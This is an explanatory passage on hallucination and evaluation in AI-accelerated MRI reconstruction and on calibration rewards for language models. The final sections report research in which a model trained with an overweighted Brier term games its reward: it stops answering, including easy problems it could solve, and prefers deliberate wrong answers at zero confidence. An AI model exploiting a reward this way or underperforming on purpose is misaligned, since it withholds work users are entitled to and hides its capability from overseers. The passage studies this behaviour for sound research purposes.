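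Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove that this conflict is general. *Distortion* is the average difference between the output and the true image. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images, whether or not each matches its original. The judge's best success rate is one way to measure it. Whenever the data do not determine the image, there is a limit to how good both can be at once. A method can improve both until it reaches that limit, after which it can improve one only by worsening the other.

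The proof covers every measure of distortion, including SSIM, so switching to a better fidelity metric does not remove the conflict. However, Blau and Michaeli find that the conflict tends to be milder for metrics that reflect what an image depicts. For squared error, they prove that perfect realism is possible with at most twice the minimum error, which corresponds to a drop of about 3 dB in PSNR. The lesion example reaches this limit exactly, since 0.095 is twice 0.0475.

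Developers can choose a point along the limit by adding a realism term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{distortion} + \lambda \times \text{adversarial loss}.$$

The adversarial loss comes from a second network trained to distinguish outputs from real images. Raising $\lambda$ produces sharper images that are less faithful to the patient. Blau and Michaeli write that medical imaging may need low distortion more than convincing detail.

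In *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024), Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues later linked this result to hallucination. They measured uncertainty as the spread of possible errors, given the data. Some of that uncertainty is inherent, because the measurements have lost information that no method can recover. They proved that perfectly realistic outputs carry at least twice the inherent uncertainty. In their tests on filling in missing parts of photographs, the methods with the most realistic results also hallucinated more. They did not test MRI, but the theorem applies to any problem where the data don't determine the image.

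### Hallucinations in the 2020 fastMRI challenge

A public contest in 2020 showed hallucinations in networks with no realism term in their loss. Researchers at Facebook and New York University assembled 7,299 clinical brain scans and held back the complete data for 894 of them. Eight groups submitted 19 entries across three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and Transfer, which used fourfold accelerated scans from manufacturers absent from the training data. The organizers chose three finalists per track by SSIM. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on six cases per track by how well each image showed the patient's disease. All the finalists had trained their networks with a loss built on SSIM or a close variant, so the training objective nearly matched the qualifying score.

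The radiologists found hallucinations in all three tracks. One fourfold reconstruction contained a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal nearby. An eightfold reconstruction showed a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edges of a tumour. Some networks made an abnormality look more like a normal fold or vessel, the error most likely to mislead a doctor. Muckley and colleagues note that these images had high SSIM scores. They give examples but no rate, and they knew of no automatic method to detect and count such errors.

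SSIM was still a fairly good guide to which network was best. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best average ranking. These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one team, AIRS Medical, won every track on both measures. The teams in second and third place had much closer SSIM scores, 0.960 and 0.959 in the fourfold track and 0.944 and 0.942 in the eightfold track, and the radiologists reversed their order both times.

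Muckley and colleagues also measured how much the radiologists agreed with one another, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.457 in the fourfold track, 0.386 in the eightfold track and 0.781 in the Transfer track, where the finalists' SSIM scores were furthest apart. In many of the disputed cases, the competing images showed the disease about equally well, so the radiologists had little to agree on. The low values therefore do not mean that the SSIM scores were misleading.

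Several radiologists said that they would not accept any of the images in the eightfold and Transfer tracks, although the winner's average SSIM was 0.952 and 0.940 in those tracks, respectively. SSIM also rewarded reproducing medically worthless noise, because it included the air around the head, where the reference images contained random noise. One team's network made the air almost perfectly black, which lowered its score by about 0.3, some 300 times the gap between second and third place in the fourfold track. A competitor in the previous year's contest had trained a separate model to put the noise back.

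These networks are now several years old. The organisers also simulated the fast scans by deleting lines from complete ones, and a scanner that runs faster may produce slightly different signals.

### New artefacts in a commercial product

Haller, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, report that AI reconstruction tools are rapidly entering clinical practice before the profession has agreed on how to assess them. They add that if a network slightly changes the contrast of its images, the change would not look like an error, but measurements of brain volume could be systematically off when doctors compare them with older scans.

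Siemens Healthineers sells one such product, Deep Resolve Boost, for its scanners. It uses a neural network to remove noise from the raw scan data, so the hospital can take fewer measurements. DiCamillo and colleagues tested it at the University of Pennsylvania and cut one scan of the lower spine from 4 minutes 14 seconds to 1 minute 1 second. They also reported better image quality, though some types of scan needed careful adjustment to avoid looking too synthetic.

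A study by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, found that scans accelerated with Deep Resolve Boost had good overall quality but local faults. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and the same as or better than that of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, which are features produced by the imaging process and not by the patient's body. Existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The new artefacts were common in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and the outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clear than on standard scans.

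Not every artefact is a hallucination, and many are easy to recognise and do no harm, so 84.8% is not the rate of misleading images. The network may not be responsible for all the artefacts, because the comparison changed both the number of measurements and the reconstruction method. Taking fewer measurements can cause aliasing, in which copies of the anatomy appear in the wrong place. Song and Kim (2025), in *Research strategy for improving aliasing artifacts caused by DRB (Deep Resolve Boost)*, tried to reduce aliasing in spine scans by changing the acquisition settings or adding a receiver coil, so they treated it as at least partly a measurement problem.

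Some of the artefacts could have misled a doctor. In two of Hakim and colleagues' patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but contained bright areas in the temporal lobes that resembled disease. Other scans from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional ones, confirmed the absence of lesions there. A department that accelerated every scan in an examination would lose part of that check.

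## MRI reconstruction: testing and training for diagnostic accuracy

PSNR hardly changes when a small infarct disappears, so developers need another way to test whether reconstruction preserves lesions. The most direct test is to have radiologists read the images. Few researchers report doing this, and even fewer check whether the radiologists' judgements match the fidelity metrics.

### What 263 studies measured

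In July 2026, Mai and colleagues searched seven databases for research on accelerated brain MRI and its errors. They screened almost 27,000 records, read 1,068 papers and kept 263 studies published between 1995 and 2026. For each study, they recorded the reconstruction method, the reported failures and how its researchers evaluated the images.

Of the 263 studies, 84 reported a fidelity metric, 57 had people assess the images, and only 18 (6.8%) did both on the same data. None calculated how closely a metric's ranking of reconstructions matched radiologists' diagnostic ratings. The fastMRI challenge came close, but its radiologists ranked the images without making diagnoses. Among studies of generative networks, 39% mentioned hallucinations or instability but only 11% had people assess the images, so awareness of these dangers didn't seem to lead to more testing.

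These counts are lower bounds. Mai and colleagues took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and database keywords, so a paper that reported SSIM only in its results section could count as having no metric. By these labels, 39 of the 57 reader studies used no fidelity metric, which Mai and colleagues find implausible. They also did not test whether two people would assign the same labels. They checked the full text of 61 supposed reader studies and found that four had no human readers. Even if the true number of paired studies were three times as high, about four in five papers would still lack the comparison.

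Mai and colleagues conclude that an evaluation of safety should meet five requirements:

- It measures a particular region or diagnostic task as well as the whole image.
- It compares the fidelity metric with readers' judgements of the same data.
- It remains valid when there is no clean reference image, for example because the patient moved.
- It reports performance on unfamiliar scanners and settings as a main result.
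- It looks for hallucinations in the image itself, not only in its fit to the scanner's data.

### A two-minute scan against a ten-minute one

Fast scans can still be good enough for much clinical work. Mai and colleagues describe a hospital study by Lang and colleagues that compared 66 pairs of scans from emergency patients and inpatients. In each pair, one scan took two minutes and used machine learning to reconstruct the images, and the other took the standard ten minutes. Two neuroradiologists, who did not know which scan was which, agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of the 66 cases and rated overall diagnostic quality about the same. The ten-minute scans had less noise and distortion, but the two-minute scans were less affected by patients' movements.

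The one discrepancy was a tiny spot where water was moving less freely than normal, which can indicate a recent small stroke. The readers saw it on the ten-minute scan, but it was less conspicuous on the two-minute scan. Lang and colleagues attributed this partly to image quality and partly to the position of the slices. The spot was smaller than the thickness of a slice, which was 4 mm in the ten-minute scan and 5 mm in the two-minute scan, so each pixel mixed it with surrounding tissue, and the network may not have erased anything.

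One disagreement in 66 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 8%. Comparing main diagnoses is also a coarse test of whether small lesions remain visible, since only scans of patients who have such lesions can show a loss. Another study in the review, by Radmanesh and colleagues, found 65 of 69 scans good enough for potential screening at accelerations of up to 14 times, but full diagnostic quality required slower scans.

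### Reader studies and model observers

In a well-designed reader study, radiologists diagnose the same patients from fast and standard images without knowing which they are seeing. The researchers then compare both sets of diagnoses with an independent source, such as the patients' later medical records. Mai and colleagues judged 22 of the 57 reader studies to be at high risk of bias in how they tested the reconstruction, for instance because readers could see the reference image while scoring the fast one. They also judged 16 to be at high risk in how they established the correct diagnosis, for instance because the researchers had used the comparison images to decide whether a lesion was real.

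Readers also cannot report a lesion if the reconstructed image shows no sign of it. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to pass as real. A doctor can usually recognise a streak or a ghost image as a fault, but may need a complete scan to identify everything a network has changed. Granstedt and colleagues warn that a network could therefore harm patients more than an older method, even if it made fewer serious errors. Reader studies are also expensive, and good results for detecting strokes do not guarantee good results for tumours.

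A *model observer* replaces the radiologist with a formula. The researcher chooses a task, such as detecting a 5 mm infarct in a certain part of the brain, and prepares many reconstructions with and without the infarct. The formula multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to give the image a score. In the simplest version, the weights follow the expected shape of the lesion. The Hotelling observer also adjusts them for the normal variation in healthy tissue, and its channelised form first reduces the image to a small number of features. The researcher then measures how far apart the scores of the two groups lie:

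$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score with lesion} - \text{mean score without}}{\text{standard deviation within each group}}.$$

If the scores are normally distributed, the probability that a random image with the lesion scores higher than a random image without it is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $d'$ is 2 for complete scans, which gives a probability of 92%. A network that halves the lesion's contrast but leaves the other variation unchanged lowers $d'$ to 1 and the probability to 76%. If the network halves both, $d'$ stays at 2, so the measure does not penalise harmless smoothing.

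This test detects the kind of local loss that PSNR averages away, but only for the lesion the researcher has chosen. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* that hallucinations are varied and often unpredictable, so no single task covers them. The researcher also needs a statistical description of the background, which is hard to supply when the network fills in part of it. Other branches of medical imaging use model observers to choose scan settings and radiation doses. Mai and colleagues found no model observers in their 263 studies, but they may have missed some because their search terms did not include the usual names for the method.

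### Comparing patches by frequency

Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) to find local errors without choosing a lesion in advance. The method slides a small window over the reconstruction and a complete scan of the same patient, and compares the two patches at each position. In the MRI test, the window was 48 pixels square and the image was 320 pixels square, so an error confined to one patch counts about 44 times as much in that patch's comparison as in an average over the whole image.

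The program separates each patch into components, from broad changes in brightness to fine ones, and calculates the correlation between the two patches at each level of detail:

$$\text{FRC}(q_i) = \frac{\sum_{q \in q_i} \hat f_1(q)\,\hat f_2^*(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_1(q)|^2 \sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_2(q)|^2}}.$$

Here $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the patches, the asterisk marks a complex conjugate, and each sum runs over a ring $q_i$ of frequencies with the same level of detail. A value of 1 means the patterns match. Even in a good reconstruction, the correlation falls at the finest levels, where noise dominates. The program finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a set value, 0.75 for MRI, and flags the patch if this happens at too coarse a level.

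To decide what counts as too coarse, researchers take patches known to contain hallucinations and set the limit just above the highest frequency at which any of them fails. Kc and colleagues had no expert-marked patches for MRI, so they used one image with a theoretical map of its errors and looked for the settings that best reproduced the map. They then tested sFRC on four brain scans from a paediatric study, using a network trained on scans of adults.

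| Reconstruction | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data, standard calculation | 30.5 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| Twofold acceleration, standard calculation | 29.2 | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| Threefold acceleration, standard calculation | 27.7 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| Threefold acceleration, neural network | 28.2 | 0.93 | 21.9% |

A medical officer reviewed the flagged patches with the team, and the great majority contained some anomaly, such as a lost fold or thickened grey matter. But the share of flagged patches does not measure the rate of hallucination, because sFRC also flags conventional artefacts. The standard calculation at threefold acceleration involves no learned expectations, yet it produced the most flags, presumably because of aliasing and blurring. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that conventional artefacts can cause sFRC to flag most of an image.

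The method also missed some errors, including distorted folds in the network's output. Because it needs a complete scan for comparison, a hospital that has taken only the fast scan can't use it to check a patient's image, though a developer can use it to test a product before sale.

### A bound on what the measurements leave open

Iagaru and colleagues avoid the need for a complete scan by asking how different two realistic images could be and still fit the same measurements. Their calculation requires a formula $f$ for how the scanner turns an image into data, a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the noise, and a collection $\mathcal{M}_1$ of realistic images. For measurements $y$, the *feasible set* is

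$$F_y = \{x \in \mathcal{M}_1 : \|y - f(x)\| < \epsilon\},$$

meaning all the images in the collection that could have produced the data. Its diameter is the greatest distance between any two of them.

Suppose the scanner that measures only the sum of two pixels has noise that is always below 0.5, and the collection contains the images (5, 5), (9, 1) and (7, 5). A measurement of 10.2 rules out (7, 5), which sums to 12, but not the other two, which both sum to 10. Those two images differ by 4 in each pixel, so the worst-case error in each pixel is at least 2 for any reconstruction.

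Iagaru and colleagues also prove that if a network's outputs are always realistic and always fit the data, it can't add a false detail larger than the greatest diameter of any feasible set. They further prove that a network can add false details because it reproduces real ones too accurately. If a lesion barely affects the measurements, a network that reproduces it very accurately in patients who have it will also show it in some who don't.

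The calculated uncertainty depends on which images are in the collection. If (9, 1) were missing, the feasible set for 10.2 would hold only one image and the calculated uncertainty would be zero. Most of Iagaru and colleagues' experiments use a finite set of existing images. The researchers prove that the calculated diameter approaches the true one as more images are suitably sampled, but with a finite set it can be too small and never too large. A large diameter is therefore a sound warning if the scanner formula and noise limit are right, but a small one offers little reassurance about a rare lesion that is missing from the collection.

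The upper limit also holds only if the network always produces realistic images, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for generative networks. An independent auditor would also have trouble getting the raw measurements, because commercial scanners typically export finished images without them.

### Stress tests with small perturbations

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for tiny changes to the raw data that would make a network draw something false. To make a target, they reconstructed a fastMRI scan and drew a short white line in the middle of the result. A program then adjusted the raw data in 150 small steps until the network's new output matched the target around the line and the original reconstruction elsewhere.

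A simple reconstruction that uses no network produced almost identical images from the original and altered brain data, with a PSNR of about 60 dB between them. The networks' images differed much more, with an average PSNR of 26.0 dB for U-Net, a common network design, and 41.7 dB for VarNet, which repeatedly compares its image with the measurements. The distortions often spread well beyond the line and sometimes resembled folds in the brain.

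Buğday and colleagues also tested whether a hospital without the original data could notice the tampering. They compared each network's output with a classical reconstruction, for both normal and altered data. The PSNR, SSIM and error scores for normal and altered data overlapped almost completely, so a hospital could not reliably use them to detect the false details.

The results show that these networks can be fragile, but not how often the problem occurs in practice. The program used knowledge of the network to find the most damaging change, and ordinary noise is unlikely to take exactly that form. Earlier studies also reached different conclusions about whether neural networks are more fragile than classical methods. No radiologists judged whether the distortions would have misled them. This kind of stress test also misses consistent errors, so a network that erased the same infarct every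 time could pass.

### Changing the training objective

These tests all examine a network after training. Some researchers have instead added the missing property to the loss by giving lesions extra weight. If every pixel in a 100 mm³ infarct counted 100 times as much, erasing the infarct would raise the loss on that scan by about 70% instead of 0.7%, so a network trained on this loss would be much less likely to erase it.

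A loss can also take account of the direction of an error. Mai and colleagues give this illustration:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{lesion}} \max(0,\, x_i - \hat x_i)^2 + \beta \sum_{\text{background}} (\hat x_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the true brightness of a pixel, $\hat x_i$ is the network's version, and $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$. Darkening a bright lesion now costs far more than the same error in healthy tissue. Making the lesion too bright costs nothing, and a lesion darker than its surroundings would need the opposite sign.

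Extra weight cannot restore information that the scanner did not collect. In the earlier example, where 5% of the patients with the same measurements have a lesion, the ordinary squared-error solution is a smear at 5% brightness. If errors on the lesion count $w$ times as much, the best brightness becomes

$$b = \frac{0.05w}{0.05w + 0.95}.$$

With $w = 100$, the network should draw a spot at 84% brightness in all of these patients, although 95% of them are healthy there. Developers might accept some false alarms to avoid missing strokes, but at this weight the image misrepresents most patients. The weights are more useful when the measurements reveal the lesion and the network fails to reproduce it only because it is small.

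Mai and colleagues identify three studies with losses that weight lesions or try to preserve fine structure. None of the studies tested the change with readers. Mai and colleagues give the sign-sensitive formula only as an illustration and did not train a network with it.

Another approach is to train a second network to predict which images radiologists prefer and use its score in place of squared error or SSIM. The review describes a study by Tang and colleagues in which seven radiologists ranked pairs of images. Two such networks predicted the rankings with 75.2% and 79.2% accuracy, although the radiologists agreed with one another only 61.5% of the time.

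The networks could achieve this without being better than the radiologists at evaluating the images. If each radiologist independently picked the generally preferred image 74% of the time, two of them would agree in $0.74^2 + 0.26^2 = 61.5\%$ of cases. A network that always predicted the generally preferred image would match any one radiologist 74% of the time.

This approach has at least been tested against radiologists' judgements, but they judged image quality, and a clearer image does not always lead to a better diagnosis. The radiologists also ranked artificially corrupted images. No study in the review had shown that the scores work equally well for accelerated scans, where errors can look like normal anatomy.

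### Lesions that nobody has labelled

A lesion-weighted loss gives extra weight only to lesions marked in the training scans. The network may learn to preserve similar lesions, but the weighting does not directly help it preserve types that are absent from the data or unlabelled.

Public data are weakest for the emergencies where a missed lesion matters most. The studies in the review name eleven public datasets, and only three contain raw data from several receiver coils. None of the eleven was assembled to cover acute stroke or brain bleeding. Two other collections, ISLES and ATLAS, have expert outlines of stroke lesions but contain only finished images, so researchers can't use them as they are to test reconstruction from real measurements.

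The fastMRI+ labels cover part of the fastMRI collection, with 7,570 boxes marking 30 kinds of brain abnormality. They include 113 labels for lacunar infarcts in 32 people, but do not distinguish new infarcts from old ones and have no category for bleeding. More labelling of the same images would not solve this, because those images do not include the diffusion scans that doctors use to identify a fresh stroke or the scans they use to look for microbleeds.

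Researchers can partly solve this problem by inserting artificial lesions into complete scans, as Iagaru and colleagues did with a cyst. They would then know exactly where each lesion was, so they could weight it in training and test whether it still appears in the reconstruction. But the network would learn to preserve the lesions its designers chose to insert, and a patient's stroke might look different from those.

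## Right-or-wrong grading and the loss of calibrated confidence

When language models are trained to answer questions, the reward usually doesn't depend on whether their expressed confidence matches how often they are right. This property is much easier to label than a lesion, because the answer key used to grade a reply can also be used to check whether the model was right to be sure of it. Models trained without that check tend to express high confidence in nearly all their answers.

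### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a key or running tests on code. The accuracy part of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was verifiable. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.3 on average by guessing. Even a 1% chance is worth 0.01, so admitting ignorance never scores better on average than guessing. A lucky guess also scores the same as a well-founded answer, so the model gains nothing by showing which answers are guesses.

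Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Their *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proves that abstaining is never the best response to a question marked right or wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Abstaining always scores 0, while at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct.

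Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model rates replies out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it declined to answer so many questions.

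Grading only partly explains *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. Models first learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but right-or-wrong grading discourages it from doing so.

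### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects $p - L(1-p)$ from answering, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple technique for reducing hallucination. The model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With GPT-5 and no stated penalty, the technique cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct ones from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the marking rules, the technique improved the scores of all four models tested, at every penalty.

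The same test shows that stating a penalty is not enough. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The argument's link between benchmarks and training is also untested. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data and methods by benchmark score, but they did not train a model under different grading. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions even though most benchmarks penalize declining, so a company can resist the pressure to reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty for mistakes, so a model that learned to be careful only when told the penalty might keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

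*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, however much models improve, because some questions have no available answer. It also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

But a model that can only answer or abstain can't express partial confidence in an answer. A doctor may want to hear a diagnosis that is 40% likely, as long as the model states that probability.

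### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The *expected calibration error* sorts a model's $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

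Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. Accuracy and confidence differ by 0.3 in the first bin and are equal in the second, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$.

A low calibration error does not make a model useful. A model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model that is perfectly calibrated because it always answers wrongly with 0% confidence.

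The *Brier score* is the average of $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. If it instead gave 90% to its correct answers and 10% to its wrong ones, it would score 0.01. The Brier score therefore improves when confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

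The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model expects the lowest penalty when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $q$ and $a$, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it stated 70% and only 0.30 if it claimed certainty.

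### Training with and without a Brier term

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added calibration to the reward. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

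One version earned 1 for an answer that matched the key and 0 otherwise. Another also had to analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reward subtracted the Brier penalty:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The researchers then tested the models on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They also left the first version unchanged and trained a second model to estimate how likely the first version's answers were to be right.

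| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often, but it did not make the model more cautious. Damani and colleagues found that the model put almost all its answers in the top tenth of the confidence scale. On HotpotQA, its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that always claims certainty has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, and this model's calibration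 error matched that share on both HotpotQA (37%) and the other tasks (46%). Calibration error rose on the other tasks because the model became surer without becoming much more accurate.

The starting model was already badly overconfident, so it had little good calibration to lose under the right-or-wrong reward. Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more models. Under this reward, calibration error on the other tasks stayed at 0.48 for one model and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for the second. The Brier term reduced the errors to 0.20 and 0.17. The evidence that right-or-wrong rewards leave overconfidence in place is therefore stronger than the evidence that they create it.

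Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from analysing uncertainty. The comparison might seem unfair because the first version never practised stating a confidence, and the researchers got a number from it by adding a sentence after its answer that asked for one. But when they told it to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The version with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

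An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the improved model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. The average also hides differences between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, where every version got about 90% right, the model that was always certain looked well calibrated only because most of its answers were correct.

### Why accuracy still pays

A model with two goals might sacrifice one for the other. It could, for instance, give answers it knew to be wrong and collect a perfect calibration score by stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward never makes this worthwhile. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $p$ minus the expected Brier penalty, which simplifies to

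$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best stated confidence is $q = p$, which scores $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. On a question with a 30% chance of success, an attempt with honest confidence scores 0.09 on average, the same attempt stated with certainty scores −0.40, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

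The Brier term weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a right-or-wrong reward, either improvement adds 0.10. In the HotpotQA experiment, any loss of accuracy was small, since the model scored 62.1% with the Brier term and 63.0% without it.

The Brier term is also closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging those penalties over many confidence thresholds produces a reward that favours both honest confidence and best effort. A model that states 60% confidence in effect answers at every threshold below 60% and abstains at every higher one. Weighting each threshold $t$ by $2(1-t)$ gives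 exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Asking the model for a confidence number therefore trains it for many possible penalties for error at once, and users can decide what level of confidence they need.

### When the added term weighs too much

The proof depends on the weight of the Brier term. If the reward is $a - k(q-a)^2$, an honest attempt earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

on average, and a deliberate mistake at zero confidence earns 0. Setting $k = 2$ gives $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right then loses 0.12 by trying, so it does better to give a wrong answer on purpose. Small improvements can even lower the reward: raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the expected value from −0.08 to −0.12.

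For any $k$ above 1, giving up earns a higher expected reward when $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. The Brier term is safe only if its weight is no greater than the reward for a correct answer. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a gain in one term can offset a loss in the other, which is one reason to consider constraints instead.

Damani and colleagues' condition for any proper scoring rule is that, at every confidence $q$, the penalty for a correct answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. With the Brier score, the difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1 - 2q$, which never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic score, another common choice, the penalty is $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The difference grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no fixed weight on the logarithmic term satisfies the condition at every confidence.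 Designers can satisfy it by making the weight small enough and forbidding confidences very close to 0 or 1.

Tan and colleagues tested several of these rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a smaller model. The table shows its accuracy after training. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are sets of math problems. HotpotQA-Modified removes two paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions lack the information needed to answer them.

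| Questions | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier term, weight 1 | Brier term, weight 2 | Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
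| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 0.0% |

At a weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to that achieved with the right-or-wrong reward. At a weight of 2, the model lost more than half its accuracy on the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified and about a sixth on the easy ones. On DeepMath-103K, it got almost nothing right at any difficulty level. On BigMath, it kept answering hard problems that it usually got wrong, even though the formula favours giving up on them.

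Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will exploit such a reward, but it may depend on whether the model can tell in advance which questions it will get right. A model that can't tell has to state about the same confidence on every question, and with a weight of 2 it gains from answering only if its overall accuracy is above 50%. The model with the right-or-wrong reward had an accuracy of 68% on BigMath and 45% on DeepMath-103K, averaged equally over the three difficulty levels, and 66% on HotpotQA, which has only one level. These figures fit the results, since the model with the exploitable reward kept answering on the two sets above 50% and gave up entirely on DeepMath-103K. On HotpotQA-Modified the average was 42%, but there the model could sometimes see that information was missing, so it could give up selectively.

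Some of this behaviour looks reasonable. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, and a penalty of 1 for wrong answers would also favour not answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. But the reward is the same for gibberish as for "Unknown". On DeepMath-103K, the model also stopped answering easy problems, about half of which it could have got right. Tan and colleagues warn that a loss on only some problems could go unnoticed if overall accuracy rose during the same training run.

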